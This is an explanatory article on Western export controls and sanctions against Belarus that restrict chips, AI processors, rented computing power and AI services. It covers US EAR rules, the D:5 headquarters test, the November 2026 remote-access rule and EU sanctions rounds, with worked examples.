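# Western export controls and sanctions on Belarus affecting chips and AI

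## Why did Western governments restrict technology exports to Belarus, and how do the US controls work?

Belarus, a country of about nine million people on Russia's western border, is Russia's closest ally. Since 2022 the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have restricted sales to Belarus of chips, computers, machine tools and software, and more recently of AI services. Much of this law copies the same governments' rules against Russia, so a Minsk company that wants to buy a server faces restrictions drafted mainly with the Russian army in mind.

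Western sanctions on Belarus began before the war in Ukraine. In August 2020 Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, claimed about 80 per cent of the vote in an election whose result Western governments refused to recognise. Police broke up the protests that followed and arrested thousands of people. The United States, the EU and the UK responded with travel bans and asset freezes on officials. In 2021, after Belarus forced a Ryanair airliner to land in Minsk and arrested a journalist on board, they went further and restricted trade in potash and oil products. These measures were a response to repression, and technology was a small part of them.

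On 24 February 2022, Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus, heading for Kyiv. On 2 March, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, extended to Belarus the controls it had just imposed on Russia. BIS's *Imposition of Sanctions Against Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) states that the controls aim to keep from Belarus the goods it needs for its own military and to stop such goods from passing through Belarus to Russia.

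The second aim follows from Belarus and Russia's shared membership of the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with a common external tariff. Goods that have cleared customs in one member state move to the others without routine customs checks, so electronics imported legally into Minsk can go on to Moscow by lorry much as goods travel from Lyon to Munich. If Washington had restricted exports to Russia but not Belarus, Russian buyers could still have obtained the restricted goods through Belarus.

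### Export controls and financial sanctions

Export controls limit which goods a seller may send to a country and for what use, while financial sanctions restrict dealings with named people or companies, whatever the goods. In the United States, BIS administers export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the Treasury administers financial sanctions. A sale to Belarus must comply with both. The lawyer Mannino (2025) explains in *Current State Of US Export Controls* that the EAR apply to an item wherever it goes, so they bind foreign traders who handle it as well as American ones.

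A government can lift sanctions and export controls separately. In September 2026 the United States took the paint maker Lakokraska and the state timber and paper concern Bellesbumprom off its sanctions list, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti's *США официально сняли санкции с двух белорусских компаний* (2026). That removed a ban on dealing with the two companies but left the export rules unchanged, so a seller still needs a licence from BIS to ship Lakokraska an American server.

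Like sanctions, some export controls target specific organisations. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a special licence for goods others might get freely. The list is still an export control because it governs the supply of goods, not payments or bank accounts.

### The rule of 2 March 2022

BIS sorts sensitive goods, software and technology into a Commerce Control List with ten categories, numbered 0 to 9. Each entry has a code, such as 3A991, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished equipment and components. In other codes, D stands for software and E for technology. Items that fall under the EAR but have no entry on the list are classified as EAR99, which covers most ordinary consumer goods.

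The March rule required a licence to export anything in Categories 3 to 9 to Belarus. Those categories cover electronics, computers, telecommunications and encryption, sensors and lasers, navigation equipment, marine equipment, and aerospace. Many of these goods already needed a licence, but the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Russia and Belarus Rule Fact Sheet* lists 58 entries, including some microelectronics, that exporters could previously send to Russia or Belarus without one. The requirement also covers transfers within the country, so an importer in Minsk needs a licence to resell a controlled server to another buyer in the city. It does not cover the release of technology to a Belarusian citizen who works abroad, though other parts of the EAR may.

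A licence requirement is only as strict as the office that grants the licences. Here BIS adopted a policy of denial, which means that it refuses applications unless a listed exception applies. For the exceptions it looks at each case and asks whether the sale would benefit the Belarusian government or defence sector, or might leak to Russia. They include:

- flight, maritime and civil nuclear safety;
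- humanitarian needs;
- government space cooperation and other government-to-government business;
- civil telecommunications infrastructure, if the applicant has its headquarters in an allied or partner country;
- the Belarusian subsidiaries and joint ventures of American, allied and partner companies.

BIS specified that the last of these does not extend to companies headquartered in Belarus. A German firm's office in Minsk could therefore have an application for new servers considered, while a Belarusian software company placing the same order would probably be refused.

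A few standing exceptions let firms export without applying for a licence. They cover equipment for news media, personal baggage, some encryption products for Western subsidiaries, and consumer communication devices for users outside the government. The consumer exception excludes servers, apart from small ones for home or personal use, so it cannot be used to equip a data centre. BIS expected the whole rule to add only 215 licence applications a year. That figure is a poor guide to how much trade the rule stopped, because few firms apply when they know they will be refused.

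The rule is stricter for the military. A seller needs a licence for any item under the EAR that is going to a Belarusian military user or for a military use, except food and medicine classed as EAR99. BIS also put the first two Belarusian military end users on the Entity List. They were the Ministry of Defence, whose entry includes the armed forces, national guard, police and intelligence services, and JSC Integral, the country's main chipmaker. BIS accused both of being close to the Russian military and of helping the invasion. On 1 April 2022 it added 24 more Belarusian military end users, according to Cassidy Levy's *Commerce Expands License Requirements on Russia and Belarus*. The committee of government departments that manages the list can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

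### Goods that never touch the United States

Controls limited to American-made goods would achieve little, because much of the world's electronics is made in Asian factories. The March rule therefore brought Belarus under two foreign direct product rules, which extend the EAR to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

The broader of the two rules applies to the whole country. Its current text, in section 734.9 of the EAR as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, sets two conditions that must both be met. First, the item must be the direct product of US software or technology on the control list, or come from a plant in which a major component is itself such a product. The item must also have an entry on the control list or appear in one of two supplementary lists. Second, the seller must know that the item is going to Belarus, Russia or occupied Crimea, or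 into equipment made in or bound for those places.

US controls cover foreign-made chips mainly through the plant clause. Semiconductor factories in Taiwan, South Korea or Malaysia use American machines, or machines built elsewhere with American technology, and one essential machine is enough for the clause to apply.

The narrower rule covers military end users on the Entity List, such as Integral. It includes EAR99 goods and applies whenever a listed organisation is the purchaser, intermediary, consignee or end user. BIS refuses all licence applications under this rule. Since August 2024 the rule has also covered firms that buy on behalf of Russian or Belarusian arms makers and intelligence services.

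The US foreign direct product rules exempt exports from places whose governments adopted similar controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* lists 38 of these places, including all EU members, the UK, Japan, South Korea and, since February 2023, Taiwan. Local law applies instead when a chip is shipped from one of them to Belarus. The exemption does not cover US-made goods, so a German dealer who wants to send a US-made processor to Minsk needs a US licence and must also comply with EU law.

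I think this bargain is sensible, but only as long as the partners' rules match.

### How the controls grew

The rule initially left out Categories 0 to 2 of the control list. Five weeks later, on 8 April 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2022) extended both the licence requirement and the country-wide foreign direct product rule to the entire list. Most goods in Categories 0 to 2 already needed a licence. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed certain composite materials, hydraulic fluids, pumps, valves and lower-grade machine tools among the goods that newly needed one.

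BIS then extended its controls to goods that had never been on the control list, identifying them by customs tariff code. In February 2023, after investigators found American-branded parts in Iranian drones on the battlefield, BIS listed simple components, including semiconductors, and extended the country-wide foreign direct product rule to cover them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Imposes Additional Export Restrictions in Response to Russia's Brutal War*, 2023). Three months later it took its widest step, requiring a licence for every tariff code in chapters 84, 85 and 90, which cover machinery and computers, electrical goods, and instruments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Expands and Aligns Restrictions with Allies and Partners*, 2023).

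The drone list covers foreign-made components through the foreign direct product rule, while the list built on the three tariff chapters applies only to goods that fall under the EAR for some other reason, usually because they are American or contain enough controlled American parts. US rules therefore allow a Chinese kettle made without such parts to go to Minsk, but can block a Chinese-made memory chip. Mannino notes that the industrial list had grown past 2,600 entries by January 2025, and that business and design software has also needed a licence since September 2024.

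The controls then stopped expanding. The licence rules for Belarus are now together in section 746.8 of the EAR. The eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, which the government updates continuously online, shows no amendment to that section between November 2024 and 20 July 2026. BIS eased restrictions on one Belarusian company in September 2025, when it allowed parts and maintenance for eight of the airline Belavia's aircraft, but it did so by letter, without amending the section.

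In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on advanced chips and remote access to computing power, which the law firm Wiley covers in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That month, BIS also extended the suspension of a rule that would treat any company at least half owned by listed organisations as if it were listed itself. The suspension runs until 10 January 2027, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, a subsidiary of Integral does not fall under the Entity List restrictions merely because Integral owns it.

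### A worked example: a processor for Minsk

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an ordinary desktop processor, far too weak to count as an AI chip. A distributor in the United Arab Emirates, which is not among the 38 partners, has a hundred of them in stock. A Belarusian software company in Minsk places an order. Neither the chips nor the distributor has ever been in the United States.

1. **The factory.** It uses at least one essential machine built on controlled US technology. The chip meets the first part of the product test.
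2. **The chip.** A processor of this sort normally falls under 3A991, a low-level entry in the electronics category, so it meets the second part as well. If it had no entry, the distributor would have to look up its tariff code in the drone list.
3. **The destination.** This is the step at which the US rule takes hold. While the chips were waiting for a buyer in Dubai, the Belarus rule did not apply to them. Once the distributor has an order with a Minsk delivery address, it knows where they are going, and it needs a BIS licence to ship them.
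4. **The exemption.** It does not help. The chips come from Taiwan, but they would leave for Belarus from the Emirates.
5. **The licence.** The buyer has its headquarters in Belarus and wants the chips for ordinary office computers, so BIS would apply the policy of denial.

If the order comes instead from a trader in Kazakhstan, and the distributor has no reason to think that the chips will go on to Belarus, the rule does not apply to its sale. But "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, according to the definition quoted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product (FDP) and De Minimus Rules* (2022), and the authorities may infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". A distributor who sees that a Minsk freight company will collect the goods, and deliberately avoids asking why, has knowledge under this definition. The sale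 then needs a licence even though the goods go to Kazakhstan first, because the requirement covers a shipment to any country if the seller knows that Belarus is the final destination.

The distributor would be in a worse position if the processor had been made in Arizona, because the ordinary licence requirement would then apply to the shipment to Minsk regardless of which machines the factory used or what the distributor knew. It would also be worse off if the buyer were Integral, because the military rule would apply and BIS would refuse the licence whatever the chips were for.

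American officials have limited power to enforce these obligations at a warehouse in Dubai, but they can, for example, cut the distributor off from American goods. In May 2023 BIS put one Armenian and one Kyrgyz organisation on the Entity List because they had prevented checks on where goods ended up and posed a risk of diversion to Russia. A dealer whose other customers also want American chips may fear being cut off more than losing a sale to Minsk.

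## Can Belarus, or a Belarusian company abroad, obtain AI chips or rent them?

The desktop processor in the last example was too weak to count as an AI chip. Processors strong enough to train and run large AI models also fall under a second set of US rules, written with China in mind. These rules cover Belarus because the EAR put both countries in the same group. A company in Minsk has almost no lawful way to buy such chips, and its subsidiary in Warsaw has hardly more options. US export law still allows some renting of these chips in a third country, though less than before November 2026.

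The chip rules use a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI processor in 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the top class, 3A090.a. A separate entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips.

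### Country Group D:5

The EAR sort countries into groups in Supplement No. 1 to Part 740. Group D lists countries of concern to the US government, with a column for each concern: national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missiles (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). The State Department decides which countries are under an arms embargo, and BIS copies that list into D:5.

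BIS created D:5 in 2013, when it took over the licensing of many less sensitive military parts from the State Department. Belarus was in the group from the start, nine years before the invasion of Ukraine, and is also in D:1 and D:3. D:5 has about two dozen members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti and the Central African Republic, so membership does not indicate that a country has an AI industry.

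D:5 adds little for a shipment to Minsk, because the 2022 rules already require a licence that BIS would normally refuse. It does close one gap, because the chip rules, unlike the Belarus rule, do not exempt foreign-made goods shipped from partner countries. A German dealer therefore needs a US licence to send a Taiwanese-made AI server to Minsk. The EU already bars that sale, so the US requirement would matter only if the EU loosened its policy.

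D:5 matters more outside Belarus than inside it. Since 2023, BIS has used the group to classify companies as well as destinations, and a company keeps that classification when it opens an office abroad.

### The headquarters test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its first broad controls on AI chips, imposed in October 2022, mainly on where the chips were going. A Chinese company that could not import them could ask a subsidiary elsewhere to buy them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) addressed this by also requiring a licence, from 17 November 2023, to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company receiving the chips was elsewhere.

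Before that date, the Polish subsidiary of a Minsk company could buy an H100 on much the same terms as any other Polish firm, if it kept the chip in Poland and had no military ties. Afterwards it could not. The 2022 Belarus rule had not changed this, because it covers goods going to Belarus and does not restrict a purchase for use in Warsaw.

The test depends on a company's head office and corporate parent, not its founder's nationality. This matters for Belarus because its software companies have moved staff, and sometimes whole businesses, abroad since 2020. A firm that began in Minsk falls outside the test if its real headquarters is now in Vilnius and it has no Belarusian company above it, but it falls within the test if it has only registered a branch in Vilnius.

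### The AI Diffusion Rule and its long end

On 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers:

- Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 close allies, which would have had nearly free access.
- Tier 2 held most of the world. Its members could have bought chips up to national limits, with higher limits for approved data-centre companies.
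- Tier 3 was D:5 and Macau, where BIS would have refused applications.

The rule also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless anyone could download their weights. Sending covered weights to a Tier 3 country would have required a licence that BIS intended to refuse. The control also applied to some weights produced abroad on American-designed chips.

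Tier 3 would have changed almost nothing for Belarusian chip buyers, who already faced the Belarus rule at home and the headquarters test abroad. The control on model weights was new, but its practical effect would also have been modest, because developers of closed models normally let customers use a model over the internet without handing over its weights. Poland, Lithuania and Kazakhstan were all in Tier 2, and the limits on their chip imports might have affected Belarus more, by leaving less computing power for Belarusians and others to rent there.

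None of this happened. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the changes until 15 May 2025, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS under Donald Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The rule's text remained in the regulations, because an announcement does not amend them.

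This made it unclear whether the headquarters test still applied to the strongest chips, the ".a" items. The Diffusion Rule had moved the test for those chips from its original section of the EAR to the section with the new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing. If the test no longer applied, the Warsaw subsidiary could buy H100s again.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to answer in writing. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that the test had applied throughout, and that non-enforcement covered only sales to companies without a headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Until further notice", legitimate data-centre operators did not have to switch off or stop servicing chips they already had. That concession suggests BIS knew some people had thought the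 test did not apply.

The US formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule only on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing the rescission, as part of a new rule on remote access. The new rule removed the control on model weights and most of the Diffusion Rule's other provisions. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia processor made in Taiwan therefore remains under US jurisdiction even if it is sold to a buyer in Warsaw and never enters Belarus.

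Countries in D:5 do not all get the same treatment. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of license applications for some AI chips bound for China and Macau, but not for Belarus. Belarus is a tiny market for American chipmakers compared with China, so nobody in Washington has much commercial reason to ask for a similar change.

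### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Until November 2026, a company that the export rules stopped from buying a chip could often rent one, sending its data to a foreign data centre and getting the results back over the internet. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity this way was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, as Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. By the same reasoning, a company could host software on a US server for foreign users, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

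The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the gap without declaring that renting is an export. It controls the chips inside the data centre. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. (Readers of the rule will find "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where they expect "AI", because a presidential order changed the government's vocabulary.)

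"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a customer reaches that level with roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so about 330 of those are enough. The threshold depends on the chips' capacity, regardless of how long the customer rents them.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, because the rule counts data centres together if they share resources and balance work as one system. The rule is less clear about how to count several customers. BIS's introduction to the rule describes computing power supplied to "an entity" from a listed country, while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of "companies" and suggests that the industry comment on how the total is calculated. If all D:5 customers count together,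 a small Belarusian firm could exceed the limit because a large Chinese firm uses the same system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping such customers on separate systems.

The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts selling significant capacity to a D:5 company, the owner or operator must get a licence for the change of use. Data centres that provided such services before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. Those that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". This threat is vague, but serious for a business that needs each new generation of chips.

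BIS will review applications case by case, which is less strict than its policy for shipments to Minsk. This does little to help a customer in Minsk, because the supplier or the data centre normally has to apply for the licence. An operator must decide that a Belarusian contract is worth the paperwork and delay, and may find it easier to turn the customer away.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network, are exempt from the licence requirement because BIS considers them less of a security threat. A large Minsk retailer could therefore rent more than 12 million TPP to rank its goods without a licence. It could not use the exemption to build a chatbot for the same shop, because generative models are not exempt, according to Antipov (2026) in *Серверы за границей, разрешение из Вашингтона*, an article on the Russian site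 SecurityLab.

It is unclear how far BIS can enforce these restrictions. Antipov cites Nikita Tsaplin, head of the Russian hosting company RUVDS, as saying that full control over end users is technically impossible. An operator can identify its direct customer and monitor the type of workload, but it will struggle to find out who is behind an intermediary. Tsaplin expects the Americans to rely on pressure instead, since income from restricted customers may not justify the risk of losing access to new Nvidia and AMD chips. Alexei Boiko, an independent analyst, expects foreign servers to become harder and more expensive to rent, though some workarounds will remain. Both were discussing Russian customers, but the rule treats Belarusian customers the same way, and a Minsk firm with a smaller budget gives an operator less reason to take the risk.

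Under the rule, suppliers are also expected to check whether people in D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control a data centre. If the data centre will not provide this information, that is a warning sign for the supplier to resolve before the sale. Belarusian owners can therefore expect questions even if their company passes the headquarters test.

The rule also requires sellers to get a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This applies whoever the buyer is, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files reports. The requirement too could reduce the supply of rentable chips, though it responds to concerns about China and has little to do with Belarus. In particular, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of passing on Nvidia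 chips. The company denies wrongdoing.

The rule also covers companies that design their own chips. A factory that makes advanced processors for an outside designer must presume that they are restricted AI chips unless it can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. A Minsk design firm would therefore struggle to get a modern factory in Taiwan to make its processor, even if the processor had nothing to do with AI.

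The rule may change, because it is an interim final rule, in force but open to public comment until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Because the officials who must interpret the rule did not draft it, they may be slower to answer questions like the one about adding up customers.

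### Three cases under the rules of December 2026

If a software company in Minsk wanted to import a server with eight H100s from a dealer in Dubai, BIS would almost certainly refuse a licence under the Belarus rule, as it would for the desktop processors, so the chip rules don't change the result.

A German firm's office in Minsk qualifies for case-by-case review under the Belarus rule, but the chip rules depend on the destination as well as the owner, so the restrictions on D:5 countries still apply. The office would do better to leave the server in Germany and connect to it from Minsk, because the November rule does not restrict the computing power it receives if its headquarters is in Germany.

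**The same server sold to a Warsaw subsidiary.** The Minsk company asks its Polish subsidiary to buy the server and keep it in Warsaw. The Belarus rule no longer applies, and the dealer would not normally need a US licence to sell a server with only ordinary processors. But the dealer needs one for a server with H100s, because the headquarters test applies. Since 2023, BIS has presumed that it will refuse licences for such buyers, so the application would probably fail. Buying from a Polish dealer instead would not help.

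Suppose instead that the owners live in Minsk but hold the Warsaw firm personally and run it from a real head office in Poland. The firm then has no Belarusian parent company and appears to pass the test. A careful dealer would still want to know who makes the decisions and whether the server might be sent east. If the head office is only a rented letterbox and the managers work in Minsk, the dealer would be unwise to rely on the Polish address.

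**A Minsk company renting chips in a third country.** The company wants to rent 64 H100s in Kazakhstan to adapt a language model. Together the chips have about one million TPP, a twelfth of the threshold. If the data centre has no other customers from D:5 countries, the November rule does not require a licence, and under BIS's older view the rental is not an export. In that case the company can lawfully use all 64 chips remotely, even though the Dubai dealer could not lawfully sell it eight.

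If the Belarusian customer wants 800 chips, it crosses the threshold, and the supplier or the data centre needs a licence. If the data centre already rents 750 to a Chinese company, the order for 64 may also need one, depending on how BIS counts chips across customers. Other limits apply at any scale. In May 2025 BIS warned that chips used to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries may require a licence. Advanced chips also need a licence to go to Kazakhstan, which is in D:1, and the Kazakh operator's import licence may restrict whom it can serve.

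Renting is the realistic option under US law for most Belarusian companies. Few software firms in Minsk would need enough top processors at once to reach the threshold of several hundred, though that threshold is low for a company training a leading model.

### Using American AI models from Belarus

Many companies do not need chips, only paid access to a finished model. The first obstacle for them is often the developer's own policy. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where they offer their services, and in 2025 neither list included Belarus. In September of that year Anthropic also barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by businesses headquartered in unsupported countries. The Warsaw subsidiary would fail that test too, but under a private contract.

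US export law has no general ban on letting people in Belarus use a chatbot. A developer could add Belarus to its list of supported countries without waiting for BIS to amend the EAR, as long as it complied with financial sanctions and did not serve prohibited users. European providers have less freedom because the EU has banned certain AI services to Belarus.

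## What do the EU and the UK prohibit, and has the United States moved away from them?

The United States, the EU and the UK imposed similar technology restrictions on Belarus in 2022, but American and European policies have since diverged. Since 2025 the United States has lifted some financial sanctions as Belarus released political prisoners, though it has not eased its restrictions on chips. The EU has kept adding restrictions, including a ban on providing AI services to the Belarusian state.

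EU sanctions bind people and companies and, unlike the EAR, do not follow the goods. They apply to anyone in the EU, to EU citizens and EU-registered companies anywhere, and to business done in the EU. The Dubai distributor with Taiwanese processors in stock needs a US licence to ship them to Minsk, but EU law does not apply to it unless it is an EU company or does part of the deal in the EU. A German dealer selling them to Minsk from the same warehouse would break EU law.

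### The EU's export bans

The EU's rules are in Regulation 765/2006, which began as an asset freeze on Lukashenko and his officials after an earlier disputed election. The Council of the European Union, where the member governments vote, amends it with each new round of sanctions. Each round normally consists of a decision, which commits the governments, and a regulation, which binds companies directly.

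On 2 March 2022, the day BIS issued its Belarus rule, the EU Council banned exports of dual-use goods to Belarus. It also banned exports of a second list of "advanced" goods, which includes ordinary electronics and computers below the dual-use thresholds. National authorities can license exceptions for a few purposes, such as medical use and civilian telecommunications. In August 2023 the Council lengthened the list of sensitive technology to bring it closer to the one for Russia, according to Ukrinform's *EU imposes new sanctions against Belarus*.

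The June 2024 sanctions addressed two routes that the original bans had left open, the first of which was transit. A Polish exporter could lawfully send a machine tool to Kazakhstan by lorry through Belarus and Russia, and had little way of knowing whether it arrived. The Council banned sending dual-use goods, advanced technology and various industrial and aviation goods through Belarus, even when the buyer is in a third country.

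The EU has also tried to prevent resale to Belarus. EU exporters of certain sensitive goods, including the electronics most often found in Russian weapons, must now put a "no Belarus" clause in contracts with buyers outside the EU and a group of partner countries. The clause forbids the buyer to re-export the goods to Belarus or for use there, and the contract must provide a remedy if the buyer breaks it. A Dubai distributor that buys chips from a German firm is therefore bound by the contract even where EU law does not apply to it. But enforcement depends on the German firm finding out about the resale and being willing to pursue its customer.

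That round also banned selling the Belarusian state software for business management and industrial design, as well as several professional services, including IT consultancy. Further rounds in February and July 2025 lengthened the export lists and tightened the financial measures.

### The ban on AI and computing services

In October 2025 the EU moved from goods and software to computing power. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2040* (2025) prohibits, from 25 November 2025, the supply of these services to the Belarusian state:

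- access to AI models;
- access to platforms for training models, fine-tuning them (adapting a trained model with more data) and inference (running them);
- high-performance computing, including computing on graphics processors (GPUs);
- quantum computing;
- commercial satellite navigation and Earth observation.

The ban has no threshold like the American one of 12 million TPP. On its face, it covers both a large cluster of GPUs and a ministry's subscription to a French company's language model. It also covers technical help and financing connected with these services, so a consultant in Vilnius is barred from helping the ministry set up the model.

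Europeans may not supply these services to the Republic of Belarus, its government, its "public bodies, corporations or agencies", or anyone acting on their behalf or at their direction. A private games studio in Minsk that rents GPUs in Frankfurt for its own work is outside the ban. If the same studio rents them to build a system for the tax authority, it is probably acting on the state's behalf, which would bar the data centre from serving it. The inclusion of public corporations matters a good deal because the Belarusian state still owns much of the country's heavy industry and several of its largest banks.

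The parallel ban for Russia is much wider, covering the Russian government and every company or organisation established in Russia. A private studio in Moscow therefore cannot rent the GPUs that its Minsk competitor can. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU’s 19th sanctions package strengthens measures to restrict Russia’s warfare capability* describes the October round as harmonising the Belarus sanctions with the Russian ones. For AI services, the round harmonised the list of services but not the list of customers. The EU's earlier bans on professional services to Belarus also covered only the state, so the difference looks like settled policy.

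National authorities may license AI and computing services that are "strictly necessary for the contribution of Belarusian nationals to international open-source projects", whose code anyone may use and change. Programmers acting as private individuals do not need this exception, because the ban does not cover them. It is more useful to someone at a state university or the National Academy of Sciences who wants to test code on a European cloud service, but the supplier must still apply for permission and show that the project needs the service.

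The same decision requires prior authorisation for almost any service to the Belarusian state that the EU has not already banned. A European company needs this authorisation to train a ministry's staff, for example.

For private customers, the obstacle is payment. The October round barred European firms from issuing payment cards or electronic money to Belarusian nationals, residents and companies, and from providing them with crypto-asset services. Ordinary bank transfers remain possible, and authorities may license the barred payment services where permitted trade needs them. But a Minsk start-up that used to pay for cloud computing with a card from a Lithuanian payments company has to find another way to pay, and the cloud provider may decide that the checks take too much effort for a small customer.

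American and European law now treat some simple transactions differently. The table covers cases in which nobody involved is on a financial sanctions list and the work has no military purpose.

| Transaction | US export rules | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A dealer in Germany ships a server with eight H100s to a private company in Minsk | Licence needed, normally refused | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
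| The dealer sells the server to the company's Warsaw subsidiary, for use in Poland | Licence needed, normally refused | Allowed |
| The company in Minsk rents 64 H100s in a German data centre | Normally no licence | Allowed |
| A civilian ministry in Minsk rents the same 64 H100s | Normally no licence | Banned |

The second row differs because the EU has no headquarters test like the American one. The EU's goods bans cover buyers in Belarus and goods for use there, so they do not apply to a Polish company using a server in Poland. The last row differs because the American rule on remote access applies only to very large amounts of computing power, whoever the customer is.

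### The rounds of 2026

The EU's Belarus sanctions expire each year unless the member governments renew them unanimously, so one government could in principle end the whole regime by refusing. In February 2026 the Council extended them without changes to 28 February 2027, according to Interfax's *EU extends Belarus sanctions for another year* (2026). At the time of the extension, they included asset freezes on 312 people and 57 organisations. The American export rule on Belarus has no expiry date and stays in force until the US government acts to remove it.

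Two further rounds followed. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/513* (2026), adopted on 23 April, lengthened the list of goods that may not cross Belarus and added a small exception for certain lubricants travelling from Hungary to Azerbaijan. From 25 May it banned the supply of managed security services, such as outsourced monitoring of computer networks, to the Belarusian state. Licences for controlled goods needed for cybersecurity are now available only for Belarusian companies that EU companies own or control. The regulation also banned transactions in Belarus's planned digital rouble and with crypto firms established in Belarus.

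The April regulation gave exporters some protection when they enforce the sanctions abroad. If a German manufacturer stops supplying a Kazakh distributor because the distributor sells banned goods to Minsk, the distributor may sue for breach of contract. EU law now bars the manufacturer from satisfying such a claim. In July the Council also let European companies recover their losses in EU courts if such a trader sues them elsewhere and they have no effective remedy there. These provisions make it less risky to refuse a doubtful order.

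The EU's mid-2026 sanctions round covered Belarus. When Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed it, she promised to align the Belarus trade restrictions so that the country "cannot serve as a backdoor for Russian trade", according to Reform.news' *European Commission Unveils 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia*. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/1846* (2026), adopted on 23 July, banned exports of drone launchers, ground equipment and servomotors, and of equipment for jamming or taking over drones. It also added four organisations to the list of those for which authorities can license sensitive goods only in exceptional cases. One is Chip and Dip LLC, which shares its name with a well-known Russian electronics retailer.

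The July round loosened the rules in one respect, to keep the internet working for ordinary Belarusians. Authorities may now license routers, SIM-type cards and some computer units for civilian communications networks, provided that neither the use nor the user is military. The computer units fall under customs code 8471 80, a miscellaneous heading that can include graphics cards. The exception does not allow AI servers, because the equipment must be for a communications network and dual-use goods need separate permission. For dual-use goods, the exception also covers only networks that the state neither controls nor mostly owns, which appears to exclude the national operator, Beltelecom.

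On 23 November 2026 the Commission proposed a 22nd package of sanctions against Russia. Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026) and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Brussels unveils 22nd Russia sanctions package draft* (2026) describe measures on banks, cryptocurrency, oil refineries, tankers and sport, and neither mentions Belarus. This is weak evidence that the package does not affect Belarus, because the EU puts its Belarus measures in separate legal acts that news summaries often omit. The package was still a proposal in early December.

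### Countries that follow the EU

Several countries outside the EU adopt its Belarus sanctions by aligning their own policies with the Council's decisions. In August 2026 Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway and Ukraine joined the measures of 23 July, according to Pozirk's *Eight countries join EU’s latest sanctions on Belarus* (2026). The main text is the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision 2012/642/CFSP* (2026), published as Decision 2026/1847. (The recitals of the accompanying regulation misprint the number as 2026/1487, which may confuse anyone who tries to look it up.)

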